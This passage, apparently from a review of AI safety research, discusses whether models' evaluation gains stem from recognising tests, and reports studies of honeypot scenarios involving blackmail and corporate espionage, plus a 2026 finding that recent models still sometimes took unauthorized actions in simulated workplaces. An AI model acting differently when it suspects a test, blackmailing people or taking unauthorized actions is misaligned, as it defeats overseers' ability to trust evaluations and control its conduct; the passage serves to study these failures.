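Jagadeesh and colleagues had a stronger check for test recognition, because 16 of their 53 evaluations used real conversations or other data from people using OpenAI's products, which should look less like tests. Their model improved on 14 of the 16, so test recognition probably does not explain all of its progress. The average gain was 3.6 percentage points on those 16, compared with 9.1 across all 53. Part of the larger figure might reflect test recognition, though the evaluations also measured different things.

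Researchers can no longer settle the question with the original honeypots and need less familiar scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four newer models from three companies on the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and concluded that the scenarios have been public for so long that current training makes models refuse them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures in new simulated workplaces and found that recent models, including Claude, still sometimes took unauthorized actions.
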